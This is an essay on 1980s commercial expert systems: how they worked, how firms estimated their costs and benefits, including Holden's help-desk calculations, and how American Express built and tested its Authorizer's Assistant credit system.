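# Commercial expert systems of the 1980s: how firms justified them and what their deployments show about the business value of AI

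## What expert systems were and why companies wanted them

An expert system is a computer program that applies stored rules and facts from a specialist field to reach or recommend a decision. Researchers at American universities built the first ones in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly for chemistry and medicine. In the 1980s companies began using them for ordinary business tasks, such as approving credit, working out which parts belong in a computer order, interpreting tax law, and advising factory operators. Suppliers promoted the programs heavily, and a few users reported savings of millions of dollars a year.

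### Rules, facts and chaining

In a conventional program of the period, such as a payroll program, the programmer wrote out the steps in order and built the specialist knowledge, such as tax bands and overtime rates, into them. An expert system held the rules and facts of its field in a separate knowledge base, usually as individual statements of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this". A general program called the inference engine compared the rules with the facts of a case and applied those that matched. *Expert Systems* (Chang, Melamud and Seabrook, 1983), a report for clients of the British consultancy Butler Cox, stressed the practical appeal of letting staff add or change one rule with little effect on the rest.

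Kingston (1987), in *Rule-Based Expert Systems and Beyond*, a talk to British accountants, gave a rule for spotting suspicious share dealing. Here it is slightly shortened, with a second rule added for illustration:

- Rule 1: If a dealer has made more than 20 deals in a share today, and the price has moved by less than 3 pence, then the dealer may be breaching the Financial Services Act.
- Rule 2: If a dealer may be breaching the Act, and the dealer earns commission on each deal, then send the case to the compliance officer.

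Forward chaining works from facts to a conclusion. Suppose the day's records show 26 deals in one share, a 1 penny price movement, and commission on every deal. Both conditions of Rule 1 hold, so the inference engine adds "possible breach" to its list of known facts. That fact meets the remaining condition of Rule 2, so the system sends the case to the compliance officer.

Backward chaining starts from a possible conclusion and looks for the facts needed to support it. Suppose the conclusion is "this case should go to the compliance officer". Only Rule 2 leads to that conclusion, and its first condition is a possible breach. Rule 1 can establish a breach, so the engine checks that rule's conditions, which are the number of deals and the change in price. No rule produces those figures, so the program looks them up or asks the user. If the price moved by 10 pence, Rule 1 fails and the engine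 drops the conclusion without asking the user about commission.

Forward chaining suited jobs in which most of the facts arrived at the start, such as a customer's order. Backward chaining suited diagnosis. MYCIN, a Stanford University program for bacterial infections, took each possible organism in turn and asked the physician for the evidence. BL Systems, the computing arm of the car maker BL, used the same method in a 90-rule program to find out why a car would not start. Chang and colleagues watched a demonstration and found the questioning laborious. The intended users were also unenthusiastic, because the program gave them no real advantage over their manuals, charts and experience.

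Research systems often also had ways to handle uncertainty and explain their output. MYCIN's experts gave each hypothesis one score for belief and another for disbelief, and the program subtracted the second from the first, so scores of 0.95 and 0.20 gave a certainty of 0.75. Most business systems did not use such scores. For explanations, a user could type "why" or "how" to see which rules had led to a question or a result. Chang and colleagues thought these explanations offered little insight because they merely listed the rules the program had used.

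### Building one

Knowledge engineers interviewed experts and turned what they knew into rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, described the process using their own projects at Xerox. The engineer collects five to ten test cases and watches an expert solve some of them, because people describe their methods less accurately than they practise them. The engineer then writes the method down and follows it literally on a case, while the expert points out missing steps. For Pride, a Xerox system that helped engineers design the paper path inside copiers, the written method ran to more than 20 pages, with over 100 pages of appendices, before anyone wrote code.

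Edward Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford work, called this stage the critical bottleneck of the field. *Expert systems in UK business*, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins's survey of 15 British companies, reports that business users saw less of a problem because they avoided projects where a skill proved hard to put into words and picked easier ones. In business, then, the bottleneck mainly limited which tasks firms attempted. British Telecom's program for repairing faulty office telephones needed seven interviews and less than ten days of the expert's time. A knowledge engineer who had never built an expert system finished its 270 rules in 14 weeks.

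Tools for building expert systems also became cheaper. One such tool was the shell, a ready-made package with an inference engine and an empty knowledge base. The idea came from Stanford, where researchers removed the medical rules from MYCIN and kept the rest, which they called EMYCIN, for use in other fields. According to the Butler Cox Foundation's *Expert Systems in Business* (1987), some shells by then cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars and ran on a microcomputer. Earlier software had cost tens of thousands of dollars and needed special hardware that cost about as much.

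That hardware was the Lisp machine, a workstation built to run Lisp, the main American language for AI programming. Lisp handles symbols and lists, while most business languages of the time handled numbers and records. Xerox, Symbolics and LMI sold Lisp machines, and in 1983 a Xerox 1100 cost between $45,000 and $180,000. Developers liked the large screens and the debugging tools, which let them revise a program while they were still working out what it should do. Most ordinary firms did not use specialist hardware. In a 1987 survey of 104 member organisations, the Butler Cox Foundation found that only 6 per cent used it, while nearly 60 per cent used standard microcomputers for experiments and small working systems. About two-thirds of the applications ran on shells.

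### What firms hoped to fix

The first reason companies wanted expert systems was that experts were scarce. Renault had few people who could correctly diagnose a faulty automatic transmission, so it built a prototype to spread their skill among its dealers. Campbell's Soup recorded the knowledge of a man who repaired its soup-cooking plant and was close to retirement. At the accountancy firm Coopers & Lybrand, the American tax experts spent most of their time on simple questions. The firm's expert system, Expertax, let general accounting and auditing staff in most of its American offices handle these themselves. In a Japanese survey that the Butler Cox Foundation cites, more than 60 per cent of respondents named greater capability for experts as a benefit, and nearly half named greater capability for non-experts.

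Firms also worried that two competent people would answer the same question differently. Coopers & Lybrand's branches could easily read the same tax law in different ways, and some of their advice could be wrong. Banks that let branch staff approve personal loans wanted every branch to apply head-office policy. A shared knowledge base makes answers more uniform, but those answers are only as good as the expert behind them. Bobrow and colleagues report that the oil-services company Schlumberger learned this late in developing its system for reading measurements from oil wells, when it found that the expert who had supplied the first rules worked in a very different style from several colleagues. Xerox found that some of its designers produced plausible designs but could not analyse them, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' work, so it built its Pride system with two experts, one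 in design and one in analysis.

Companies also wanted expert systems because conventional software was hard to change. Some business rules are intricate and change every few months, and each change meant reworking a program whose parts all depended on one another. At Britain's Department of Health and Social Security, the rules on who could claim which benefit, and how much, changed often, and even a minor amendment could take many person-years of programming. In an experiment with a logic-programming language, the department's own staff, with help from Imperial College, wrote 90 per cent of the rules in ten days.

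The contrast is striking, but it compares a prototype with the upkeep of a national system. Kingston warned that rules become less independent as a system grows, so a new rule can have unexpected effects throughout the program, especially under forward chaining. Chang and colleagues thought a large knowledge base was just as hard to maintain as to build. Firms that bought expert systems to avoid the cost of changing software still paid some of it.

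### Whose knowledge it was

Business expert systems usually held the knowledge of ordinary skilled staff rather than that of a surgeon or a geologist. The Butler Cox Foundation looked at more than 200 practical applications and found more that drew on "specialists" and "technicians", such as loan officers and telephone engineers, than on experts in the grander sense. Clerks and administrators used many of the systems. For d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, the expert was the person who actually did the job and whom colleagues regarded as good at it. They cautioned that managers tended to nominate a head-office specialist with no recent experience of the work.

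Experts' practical knowledge often departs from the written procedure. In *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, d'Agapeyeff gives the example of a bank that handled the estates of people who had died. The law reduced the formalities for estates worth less than £5,000. A conventional program would apply that limit exactly, but an experienced member of staff would also apply the reduced formalities to an estate of £5,200, because the bank already had safeguards for the smaller ones. d'Agapeyeff called this "know-how", and his company, Expertech, sold tools for capturing it. He conceded that his evidence of success was mainly anecdotal. Still, he describes a Finnish bank that used about 3,000 rules to support lending to farmers in all its branches, and a program for diagnosing burner faults that British Petroleum sent to 30 refineries.

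Routine work had a commercial advantage because a task that hundreds of clerks perform every day offers more chances to save money than one that a single authority performs twice a year. Bobrow and colleagues also recommended routine tasks, but for technical reasons, and suggested choosing ones that would take an expert an hour or two. Shorter tasks probably had simpler solutions, and longer ones usually required too much knowledge.

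### Deciding, advising and checking

Expert systems also differed in how much they left to people. Some made decisions without a person approving each one. Northwest Airlines, for example, used one to change the number of seats available in each class and at each fare as a flight's departure approached. The Butler Cox Foundation credits the system with increasing the airline's market share and revenue but gives no figures.

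Far more expert systems gave advice. British Gas had a program that predicted how long the tubing in a gas well would last before it corroded. By the company's account, it cut a specialist's half-day task to a few minutes, and the specialist still reviewed each answer and added a personal judgement before passing it on. American Express's Authorizer's Assistant also gave advice, recommending whether to approve a card purchase. The company still pays the person who receives the advice, so the system's value depends on how much of that person's time it saves or how often it improves a decision.

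A third use was to check work that people had already done. National Westminster Investment Bank was developing a system to compare every trader's transactions with a set of rules and report any breach to the compliance officer. Pride could inspect an engineer's design as well as propose one, and in one test it found flaws and suggested a design that avoided them. Automated checking was worthwhile only if it took little time. Bank of America had a program that looked for errors in letters of credit, in which a bank guarantees payment to an exporter. Answering the program's questions took longer than checking the letter by hand, according to Kingston, and the bank used it mostly for training.

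### From laboratory to boom

Work on DENDRAL, which helped chemists infer the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements, began at Stanford in 1965. Feigenbaum had argued that AI research was tackling problems that were too large and vague, and that researchers would learn more from narrow, specific ones. MYCIN followed in the 1970s. Commercial use dates from about 1980, when Digital Equipment Corporation began using the program later known as XCON to configure its computers. In 1983, Chang and colleagues listed 41 principal expert systems, of which 22 came from Stanford and only XCON had a genuine commercial impact. They advised most companies to confine themselves to small experiments.

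In October 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for a new kind of computer in which expert systems would play an important part. Western governments and firms responded with programmes that included Alvey in Britain, Esprit in the European Community, and a joint research company funded by eleven American computer suppliers. Estimates of spending on expert systems in 1986, excluding government investment, ranged from $400 million to $1 billion in the United States and from $80 million to $160 million in Europe. These wide ranges show that the size of the market was poorly known.

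In 1987 the Butler Cox Foundation reversed its earlier advice and declared expert systems ready for business. In its own survey, only 13 per cent of the 104 members had a system in operation, and 62 per cent were still experimenting, piloting or developing. D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that the most experienced companies in Britain had 8 to 12 working applications each, while some well-known companies had yet to deliver one. *New Scientist* had already run the headline "Expert systems: the bubble bursts" in December 1986, and the suppliers' market soon collapsed.

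## How companies estimated costs and benefits before building

Firms in the 1980s had no standard way to estimate in advance whether an expert system would pay for itself. Researchers had judged the early programs after building them, mainly on technical merit. Roger Clarke (1989) thought this was reasonable for a young technology, because strict accounting would have stifled research. But companies were spending their shareholders' money on systems that took a long time to build and might not work. Clarke argued that a company should estimate costs and benefits before committing to a system, and decide on economic grounds.

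To help managers do this, Clarke drew up a list of risks. Some ruled a project out. For example, a program could not judge wine, because the taster's criteria exist only in the senses, and it could not keep up with a market that changed faster than anyone could write rules. Other risks only raised the cost. Lending to employees, partnerships and family companies calls for different knowledge, so a bank would need several knowledge bases to cover them all. The expert might be too busy to help, professional staff might resent the program's advice, and a firm whose system wrongly refused someone credit might face a legal claim. Clarke attached no figures to these risks, so managers could use the list to identify uncertainties but had to work out the figures themselves.

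### What a system cost

Software and hardware were the easiest items to price because suppliers gave quotations, but they were often a small part of the total. In *A Multiple Perspective Approach Towards the Assessment and Development of Expert Systems*, a doctoral thesis at Cranfield in England, Holden (1991) estimated that software and hardware would make up less than a fifth of the cost of building a help-desk system for a British manufacturer.

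Experts' time was harder to price. The simplest method was to use the expert's salary, while the most accurate would have been to use the expert's real value to the company, which was very hard to measure. Holden used the cost of replacing the expert, including training a successor, which came to £30,000 a year, or £19.61 for each productive hour.

The number of hours needed with an expert was also uncertain, and the knowledge engineer's workload depended on it. Holden estimated that five hours with an expert led to 15 hours of further work. A common rule of thumb allowed one month for every 100 rules, but it covered only the knowledge base and left out testing, screen design and installation. A researcher at Schlumberger told Chang and colleagues that the user interface alone might take 80 per cent of the programming effort. Holden also cites a 1989 report from Britain's Department of Trade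 and Industry, which put the effort for large planning systems at 11 to 22.5 person-months and for diagnostic systems at 10.5 to 17. According to the report, many of the true costs had not been recorded because most systems had started as research.

Many systems needed links to a company's existing databases. In 1987 suppliers told the Butler Cox Foundation that more than a quarter of their applications exchanged data with a customer's main computer systems or formed part of them. Conventional programmers usually wrote these links. In *Managing Expert Systems*, Weitz (1990) advised firms to budget for those programmers as well as the knowledge engineer, and for training, travel, day-to-day operation and updates.

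Upkeep was the hardest cost to predict. Firms usually estimated it as a percentage of the building cost. Holden assumed 10 per cent a year for a fairly stable subject, and thought it could reach 30 per cent for a large or fast-changing system. Some of the cost never appeared in a budget. At a Digital Equipment Corporation repair centre in France, technicians spent time helping knowledge engineers update a system, and the manager complained that company rules did not let him count those hours as productive.

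### Which benefits had a price

Staff time was the easiest benefit to estimate. A firm could multiply the number of cases by the minutes saved on each and by the hourly cost of staff. According to the Butler Cox Foundation, an expert system at the American aircraft maker Northrop cut the time needed to plan how to manufacture a part from between 8 and 12 hours to one or two. Saving those hours saves money only if the firm then employs fewer planners, avoids hiring more, or gives its planners other work worth paying for.

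Savings in materials were also easy to price, because a firm could start from its own bills. The British cement maker Blue Circle forecast that a kiln-control system would cut energy costs by 10 per cent compared with the way it already ran its kilns. It also expected the kilns' heat-resistant linings to last 30 per cent longer, because the kilns would run at lower temperatures, and estimated the resulting saving at $450,000 a year for each kiln.

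Firms that expected a system to let them grow without hiring also had to forecast demand. The Singapore port authority was spending about $1.5 million on a system to plan the loading and unloading of container ships. It expected to move 640 containers in eight hours instead of 500. The extra capacity would bring in money only if enough ships came to use it.

To estimate the value of fewer errors, a firm needed to know how often its staff made mistakes and what each mistake cost. British Nuclear Fuels knew that an unnecessary shutdown of a nuclear power station cost it $2 million a day, but not how many shutdowns it would prevent with a system that helped operators interpret their instruments. The value of consistency was even harder to estimate because customers did not pay separately for it. Firms benefited from it indirectly, through fewer disputes, corrections and bad decisions.

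Firms could estimate the value of faster training from the weeks it saved and the trainees' pay. British Telecom used an expert system to let new engineers repair old office telephone exchanges, which reduced the cost of teaching them about obsolete equipment and kept the exchanges earning money for longer. The Butler Cox Foundation gives no figures for either benefit. Firms could roughly estimate the value of retaining expertise from the cost of hiring and training a replacement, but this could overstate the value if the expertise would be needed only for a limited time. For example, one firm recorded the knowledge of the person who ran a pension scheme for former employees of a company that had changed hands many years earlier.

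Clarke distinguished systems that found a rare opportunity worth a large sum from those that made a small gain thousands of times, as when clerks processed applications. Most business systems relied on small, frequent gains, which are easier to estimate in advance because a firm can count the cases it already handles.

### Payback and net present value

The simplest way to combine these figures is the payback period, the time a project takes to return the money spent on it:

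Payback period = cost of building ÷ (yearly benefits − yearly running costs)

Blue Circle expected a payback period of six months. The measure is easy to understand, but it ignores everything that happens after the money comes back. It also treats a pound received in three years as equal to a pound today. Net present value corrects both faults. It reduces each future gain by a yearly discount rate, adds up the results over the system's life, and subtracts the cost of building:

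Net present value = −C + (B₁ − R₁)/(1 + r) + (B₂ − R₂)/(1 + r)² + … + (Bₙ − Rₙ)/(1 + r)ⁿ

C is the building cost, B and R are each year's benefits and running costs, r is the discount rate, and n is the number of years the firm expects to use the system. A positive result means the project earns more than the discount rate.

### A help desk, item by item

Holden's client, which had sites in Manchester and Preston, employed four computer specialists who spent about a fifth of their time answering colleagues' questions about faulty equipment. Holden proposed a help desk where a single, less qualified operator would take the calls, use an expert system to solve the routine problems, and pass the rest to the specialists. The company had no reliable records of these calls, which had always gone through informal contacts. A two-week log showed an average of 67 a day. The specialists thought the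 help desk could handle 48 of them, and Holden assumed it would settle 70 per cent.

| Yearly cost | Specialists only | With the help desk |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists' time on faults | £23,647 | £7,094 |
| Operator | – | £8,000 |
| Telephone calls | £5,628 | £5,628 |
| Hardware and its maintenance | – | £644 |
| Updating the system | – | £1,214 |
| Total | £29,275 | £22,581 |

The help desk would therefore save £6,694 a year. Holden put the cost of building it at £12,144, made up of £6,000 for the developer, £4,000 for the specialists' time, £1,500 for a shell and £644 for hardware. (The thesis prints £5,647 for the specialists' time, but its own count of 204 hours at £19.61 comes to £4,000, which matches the total.) Dividing the cost by the annual saving gives a payback period of 1.8 years. Holden did not discount the figures at this stage. Discounted at 5 per cent over the planned life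 of three years, they give a net present value of about £6,100.

Two assumptions made the project look better than it might have elsewhere. First, the developer was Holden, a research student who cost the company £6,000 for ten months' work. At three times that pay, the payback period would be more than four years, longer than the company expected to use the system. Second, the largest saving, about £16,500, was the value of specialists' time. The specialists would move on to more valuable work, so this saving would not reduce the wage bill, while the operator's £8,000 would add to it.

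Holden tested how far the result depended on other assumptions. If upkeep cost 30 per cent of the building cost each year instead of 10, the payback period rose to 2.85 years, and at 50 per cent it rose to 6.6. If the specialists' time was worth a quarter less, the period was 4.2 years, and if gathering and programming the knowledge took twice as long, it was 3.1 years. Of the changes tested, only a higher value for the specialists' time and a steady rise in calls improved the result. The rise in calls shortened the period to 1.5 years.

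Holden also considered alternatives that needed no new software. The company could train its staff to solve their own problems, but turnover was too high in some departments. The specialists could take turns on a manual help desk, but asking experts to answer telephones was a sensitive matter. A computer operator could do the job full time, which Holden accepted would be cost-effective, but none of the operators was likely to want the work and no specialist had time to train one. Many justifications of the period compared an expert system only with existing practice, and would have missed an option like this.

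Covering every type of computer proved too ambitious, so Holden limited the system to office equipment. It then received 36 calls a day instead of the estimated 67. Two trainees on £14,000 a year each answered the calls, instead of one operator on £8,000, which narrowed the gap between their cost and the specialists'. Holden also added the specialists' work on the abandoned first version and raised the allowance for upkeep to 15 per cent. The building cost rose to £15,149, and the first-year saving fell to £1,743. The payback period became 8.26 years, and the net present value over three years was minus £9,420.

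### Benefits without a price

Holden concluded that the help desk could not be justified on cost alone, but did not think this made it worthless. The calculation did not count that trainees learned faster, that the company kept a record of its specialists' knowledge, or that staff might lose less time to broken equipment. Other writers had urged firms to put a figure on every such benefit, but Holden thought this would take a lot of work, produce large errors, and perhaps fail to convince accountants.

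A firm can still calculate how large an unmeasured benefit would have to be to cover a shortfall. Holden's shortfall was about £3,500 a year, or roughly 40 pence a call, which is less than three minutes of a trainee's time. Quite a small reduction in the time staff lost to each fault would have changed the verdict. Holden did not measure that reduction, so the system's full value to the company remains unknown, although the failure of the cost case is well documented.

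Clarke explained why such figures were often missing at the start. Many systems at first improved only speed, accuracy or the ability to check how someone had reached a decision. Those improvements made or saved money later, once the company had changed its procedures to use them. This is plausible, but supporters of a weak project can always use it as an excuse, so a forecast of later gains is useful only if it includes a date and something to measure.

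Firms could also rate a proposed system with points instead of estimating its value in money. In 1987 the trade publication *EDP Analyzer* printed a questionnaire for this, which the Butler Cox Foundation recommended as an aid. One question asked whether the company needed to spread one talented person's knowledge more widely, with answers ranging from "definitely" to "no". A score above 30 on the questions about business need meant an excellent opportunity, and a score below 20 meant that the payback might be insufficient. The scores could help managers compare ideas, but could not show whether any of them would earn back its cost.

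### Paying to avoid a loss

The benefits of legal compliance systems were especially hard to estimate because they came mainly from avoiding breaches. From October 1988, British financial firms had to make sure that their staff followed good professional practice, such as recommending the product that best suited the client rather than the one that earned the firm the most. National Westminster Investment Bank's system for checking traders' transactions cost more than $500,000 in software and hardware. The Butler Cox Foundation weighed this cost against the substantial fines and loss of licence that the bank could face if negligence led to a serious breach.

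It did not estimate the size of those losses or the chance of suffering them, though the system's value depends on both. Suppose that a serious breach would cost a bank $50 million and that a $500,000 system lasts five years. Leaving upkeep aside, the system breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of a breach by 0.2 percentage points. With a possible loss that large, almost any compliance system looks worthwhile, and the bank has no good way to check its assumptions beforehand. The law simplified the decision by requiring the bank to monitor its staff somehow, which the Foundation thought almost impossible to do by hand. The bank was therefore choosing between this system and other ways of meeting the same duty.

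A much cheaper system helped protect employers from a smaller legal risk. *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Kingston, 1989) describes a program from the management consultancy Robson Rhodes that advised companies on dismissing staff. It asked about the employee, assessed whether an industrial tribunal was likely to find the dismissal unfair and how much compensation the company might have to pay, and recommended a procedure. Robson Rhodes built it in four person-months with Xi Plus, a shell sold by d'Agapeyeff's company Expertech, and the two firms marketed it together.

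The program's makers had sold more than 100 copies by mid-1988. Development took four months, or less than one working day per copy, not counting marketing and any updates when the law changed. Kingston does not give the price, so the profit is unknown, but selling the program spread the development cost over many customers. A single employer that rarely dismissed anyone could hardly have justified four months' work on a program for its own use.

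### From very high payoffs to ordinary ones

General advice to companies changed a great deal in four years. In 1983 Chang and colleagues thought a full-scale expert system would cost at least $500,000, and more realistically $1 million or more. The risk of failure was also high. A firm often had to do substantial development work before it could find out whether it had chosen a suitable technique or could gather all the necessary knowledge. Some projects would therefore stop only after most of the money had been spent.

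This kind of risk raises the return a project needs. If a $1 million project has a one-in-three chance of working, it must bring in $3 million when it succeeds just to break even on average. The Butler Cox Foundation therefore advised companies to attempt only applications with a very high potential payoff.

In 1987 the Foundation said that costs were now in line with likely benefits, mainly because cheap shells and ordinary microcomputers had made it cheaper to start. It also thought that firms better understood the problems of introducing expert systems, so costs were less likely to run out of control, and it could point to many more small systems in use.

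The evidence on benefits had improved much less. The Foundation still knew of only a few systems that brought substantial business benefits, alongside hundreds or perhaps thousands that were "beginning to provide some benefits". Cheaper tools did not reduce the cost of experts' and knowledge engineers' time, which was the larger expense in a project like Holden's. The new advice was therefore sound for small projects, where the purchase of special equipment had been the main obstacle. It was a weaker justification for large ones, and several American companies were by then spending millions of dollars on a single system.

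### Four grounds for approval

Managers approved expert systems because they expected a return they could measure, a pilot had shown the system was worth building, they hoped to gain an advantage over competitors, or they wanted to learn about the technology. For many projects, they had more than one of these reasons.

Firms needed the most information when they justified a system by its measured return. Weitz describes how a Digital team at Nijmegen in the Netherlands sought approval for a system to help technicians repair circuit boards. When a customer's computer failed, Digital replaced the faulty board and sent it to a local repair site, or to Nijmegen if it needed more extensive testing. The company had to own enough spare boards to cover all those in transit or under repair. If local technicians could repair more boards, the boards would return sooner and Digital would need fewer spares.

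The team estimated this saving from the number of boards, the share sent to Nijmegen, the turnaround time in each place, the price of a board and the cost of holding stock. It then varied the inputs to see how much the estimate changed. In an invented example, if 1,000 boards a month came back one month sooner, Digital would need 1,000 fewer spares. If each spare cost $500 and holding it cost 20 per cent of that price a year, Digital would save $100,000 a year. The team expressed the other benefits, such as faster diagnosis and shorter training, as percentages and gave them no dollar value.

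After six months of full use, average repair times were between 6 and 20 per cent below the company's standard, short of the 33 per cent target managers had set earlier. Digital still calculated that the yearly savings from faster repairs and quicker learning were greater than the cost of building and maintaining another similar system, which it put at $25,000 to $50,000. This calculation left out savings on the stock of spare boards, the only saving the team had modelled in detail. The managers most valued a benefit that the original estimate had not included. Less experienced technicians could do more, which made busy periods easier to manage.

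When a firm could not predict the return, it could pay for a pilot first, as American Express did with its credit system. Weitz recommended agreeing on a standard for success, holding a demonstration within two to eight months, and then deciding whether to continue. This limited the loss if the idea failed. A pilot mostly tested whether the program gave good answers, but a full system also needed computing capacity, terminals for every user and changes to established procedures. The Butler Cox Foundation heard of a "surprisingly large number" of apparently successful pilots that companies abandoned after working out the cost of full use. These companies could have at least roughly estimated that cost before they started.

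Companies justified larger sums with less evidence when they sought a competitive advantage. The Foundation advised leaders in fast-moving markets to treat expert systems as a strategic weapon, though it admitted this was the most expensive and riskiest approach. It said companies under less pressure could use them for particular problems as the need arose, and cautious ones could wait until the products had matured. Coopers & Lybrand spent about $1 million on its tax adviser, Expertax. The Foundation says the firm gained an important competitive advantage, but does not report any increase in clients or fees. Estimates of such a gain also have to allow for what rivals will do. Clarke warned that a late entrant might build a better system and take the pioneer's market.

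Learning was the easiest justification for a project to meet, even if the project earned nothing. In 1983 Chang and colleagues expected small experiments to cost $30,000 or more and to be useful mainly for learning. Four years later the Foundation complained that too many early projects had been interesting exercises that worked technically but led to nothing because no part of the business needed them. It advised companies to find a manager among the intended users who wanted the system and would support it.

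Mars Group Services, which ran computer systems for the confectionery maker Mars, bought the least expensive package it could find to learn about expert systems. It chose to diagnose faults in its communications network because one employee, Sal Pinto, knew both the network and how to program. Pinto finished the system in five days, and by mid-1983 the company's computer operators were using it to locate faults.

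## Credit decisions at American Express

American Express built a much larger system than Pinto's, for decisions that could lose it money within seconds. The company set no limit on how much its cardholders could owe, as long as they paid the whole balance at the next bill. According to the Butler Cox Foundation, this policy distinguished the card from Visa and MasterCard but often caused difficulties for the staff who approved purchases.

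A card issuer that sets a fixed limit can decide most purchases by checking whether the customer has enough credit left. American Express set no such limit, so it had to judge whether the customer was likely to pay for the purchase and whether the person in the shop was really the customer. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gave the example of a usually careful spender who wants to buy a $5,000 Oriental rug, which might be a rare luxury or part of a buying spree. With about 20 million American cardholders, according to Time, the company needed many people to handle such cases even if they made up a small share of purchases.

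### From the shop to the authorizer

The shop's request went first to a mainframe, where statistical models approved most purchases without human help. The system passed on the rest, known as referred transactions, for further judgment. According to Kingston, purchases were typically referred because the cardholder had not paid earlier charges or because the size or frequency of the purchases suggested fraud.

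In 1987, 300 credit authorizers at four sites handled these cases. They often had to consult as many as 13 databases to reach the right decision. The Foundation described the process as relatively slow and a potential bottleneck.

Authorizer's Assistant retrieved the cardholder's past transactions and other records for the authorizer and applied rules that came from experienced authorizers. If the records left a doubt, it supplied polite questions for the authorizer to ask the cardholder by telephone. It then assessed the cardholder's creditworthiness and recommended approving or refusing the purchase. Another screen listed the conclusions behind the assessment, each with a short statement of the company policy that justified it. Authorizers could compare these statements with the case without knowing how the program worked, which made the statements more useful than the bare lists of rules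 that had disappointed Chang and colleagues in 1983.

In an invented version of Time's example, the rug buyer has paid every bill for six years and has never spent more than $600 in one shop. The mainframe refers the purchase because of its size. Authorizer's Assistant finds the good payment record but also three other large purchases in the past week, so it suggests asking the cardholder about them. The system recommends approval if the cardholder is furnishing a new house and can confirm some personal details, or refusal if the answers do not match the records.

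In the 1987 version, the authorizer still spoke to the cardholder and made the final decision. *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992) describes a later system that settled some referred transactions itself and sent the rest to an authorizer with its advice. Two of the paper's three authors worked for American Express and the third for Inference, which supplied the software. The paper does not give the share of cases that the system settled alone, so the amount of work it removed is unknown.

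Press reports concentrated on the automatic decisions. According to the Los Angeles Times review of *The Rise of the Expert Company* (1988), by Feigenbaum and two colleagues, computers at American Express could analyse a customer's spending over the past week and decide on a purchase within a second. That speed was possible only when nobody had to telephone the cardholder.

### An abandoned project and a research fund

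American Express had already failed with one AI project. *AI at AmEx*, a Dr. Dobb's magazine column from soon after the summer of 1992, describes K:Base, a Lisp-based system the company began exploring in 1984. It was meant to track exchange rates and get the best value for money the company sent abroad. The project was too broad and poorly defined, and the company eventually abandoned it amid office politics and complaints that the supplier had promised too much.

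In late 1984 Louis Gerstner, who ran the division responsible for the cards, decided that the company was taking too few large technical risks. He set up a research fund that would pay the whole cost of a promising project, which could be more than $1 million. Business units submitted about 80 proposals, and the company chose five. It expected about half its projects to fail.

Some units treated the free money as play money and proposed projects of little long-term use, so the company changed the terms. The fund now paid 40 per cent, the unit that wanted the system paid another 40 per cent, and a second unit with an interest in the result paid the remaining 20 per cent. A project therefore needed two units willing to spend their own budgets on it. The chairman, James Robinson, protected the research money from other departments.

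The main work on Authorizer's Assistant began in mid-1985, within a year of the fund's creation. Dr. Dobb's does not list the five winning proposals, but given its timing and size, the project was probably one of them.

### The pilot and the rollout

American Express first used an expert-system shell to check that such a system could make credit decisions at all. It then paid for a pilot to establish that AI had a place in the company, without tying that conclusion to a particular product, and to collect the authorizers' expertise and turn it into rules. The first prototype took almost six months and had 520 rules, according to a Computerworld article quoted in *Authorization Assistance* (Wiseman, 2003).

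By April 1986 the company had a prototype that ran on its own. Its developers used ART, an expensive package from Inference, on a Symbolics Lisp machine. The company's credit policy changed several times during development, and Kingston reports that ART made it easy to modify the system to match. This gave American Express the flexibility that many firms hoped for when they chose expert systems over conventional software.

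A stand-alone prototype could give advice about a case, but it could not receive a referral from the mainframe, collect the cardholder's records or display its answer on an authorizer's screen. The Lisp machine and the mainframe had incompatible hardware and software, so American Express placed a Sun microcomputer between them to relay information. According to the Foundation, connecting the machines was harder than any other part of the project, including building the knowledge base.

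The company had few examples to follow. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) reports that companies began running expert systems on mainframes in 1989 so that many people could use them at once. Some suppliers that had doubted expert systems could run on mainframes hurried to produce versions that did. In 1987 the Foundation had found that administrative systems were spreading more slowly than technical ones, and expected them to spread faster once there were better tools for connecting them to a company's main computers.

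After the pilot proved the business case, management paid for a rollout into the company's IBM production environment. Integrating the system with the mainframes was again a large part of the work. None of the accounts gives the figures in the business case or the project's cost, so the payback period is unknown.

*Beyond technology* (Goldsmith, 1990) reports that American Express regarded success with new technologies as primarily a management issue and had formed a panel to study what helped or hindered them. The history of Authorizer's Assistant only partly supports this view. The fund and the chairman's backing were management decisions, but the hardest work was technical, though little of it involved AI.

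### What the accuracy test measured

The best-known result comes from a validation test in which the company compared the program's decisions with those of human authorizers. The Foundation reports that the system was correct in 96 per cent of cases and the authorizers in 85 per cent. Kingston gives 96.5 per cent for the system and the same 85 per cent as an average for the authorizers, and adds that the system was much faster on most cases. On these figures, the system made about four errors in every 100 decisions and the authorizers made 15.

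Neither the Foundation nor Kingston says how the testers defined a correct decision, how many cases they used, or whether anyone later checked that cardholders had paid. Kingston thanks an employee of Inference as one of his sources, so the supplier may have provided the figures. The two reports are similar enough that they probably describe the same test, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

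The meaning of the result depends heavily on how the testers defined a right answer. If senior authorizers decided which answers were right, the test measured agreement with them, which favored the program because its rules came from people like them. An ordinary authorizer who used a different but reasonable method would have lost marks. If the testers checked decisions against company policy, they mostly measured how consistently the program and the authorizers applied it.

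Repayment would have been a stronger standard, but a company can observe it only for the purchases it approves. It cannot know whether a customer it refused would have paid, so a test based only on repayment would miss every good customer the program had turned away.

The number of cases also matters. If the testers used 50 cases for the program and another 50 for the authorizers, an observed gap of 11 percentage points would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about zero to 22 points. With 500 cases each, the interval would narrow to between 7 and 15 points.

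A simple count also gives every mistake the same weight. Approving a $5,000 purchase that nobody pays for costs far more than refusing a genuine $20 purchase, although a customer angered by the refusal may stop using the card. *Fighting Fraud with Machine Learning at American Express*, a 2018 Harvard student essay, cites an estimate that card issuers lose 13 times as much from blocking genuine purchases as from fraud. That ratio may not have held in the 1980s, but it is a good reason to ask which kind of mistake the program reduced.

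The comparison also treated the program and the authorizers separately, but in daily use authorizers saw the program's advice and could reject it. They might have caught some of its errors or overruled it when it was right, so their combined accuracy could have been higher or lower than 96 per cent. The average of 85 per cent also doesn't show how well the best authorizers did.

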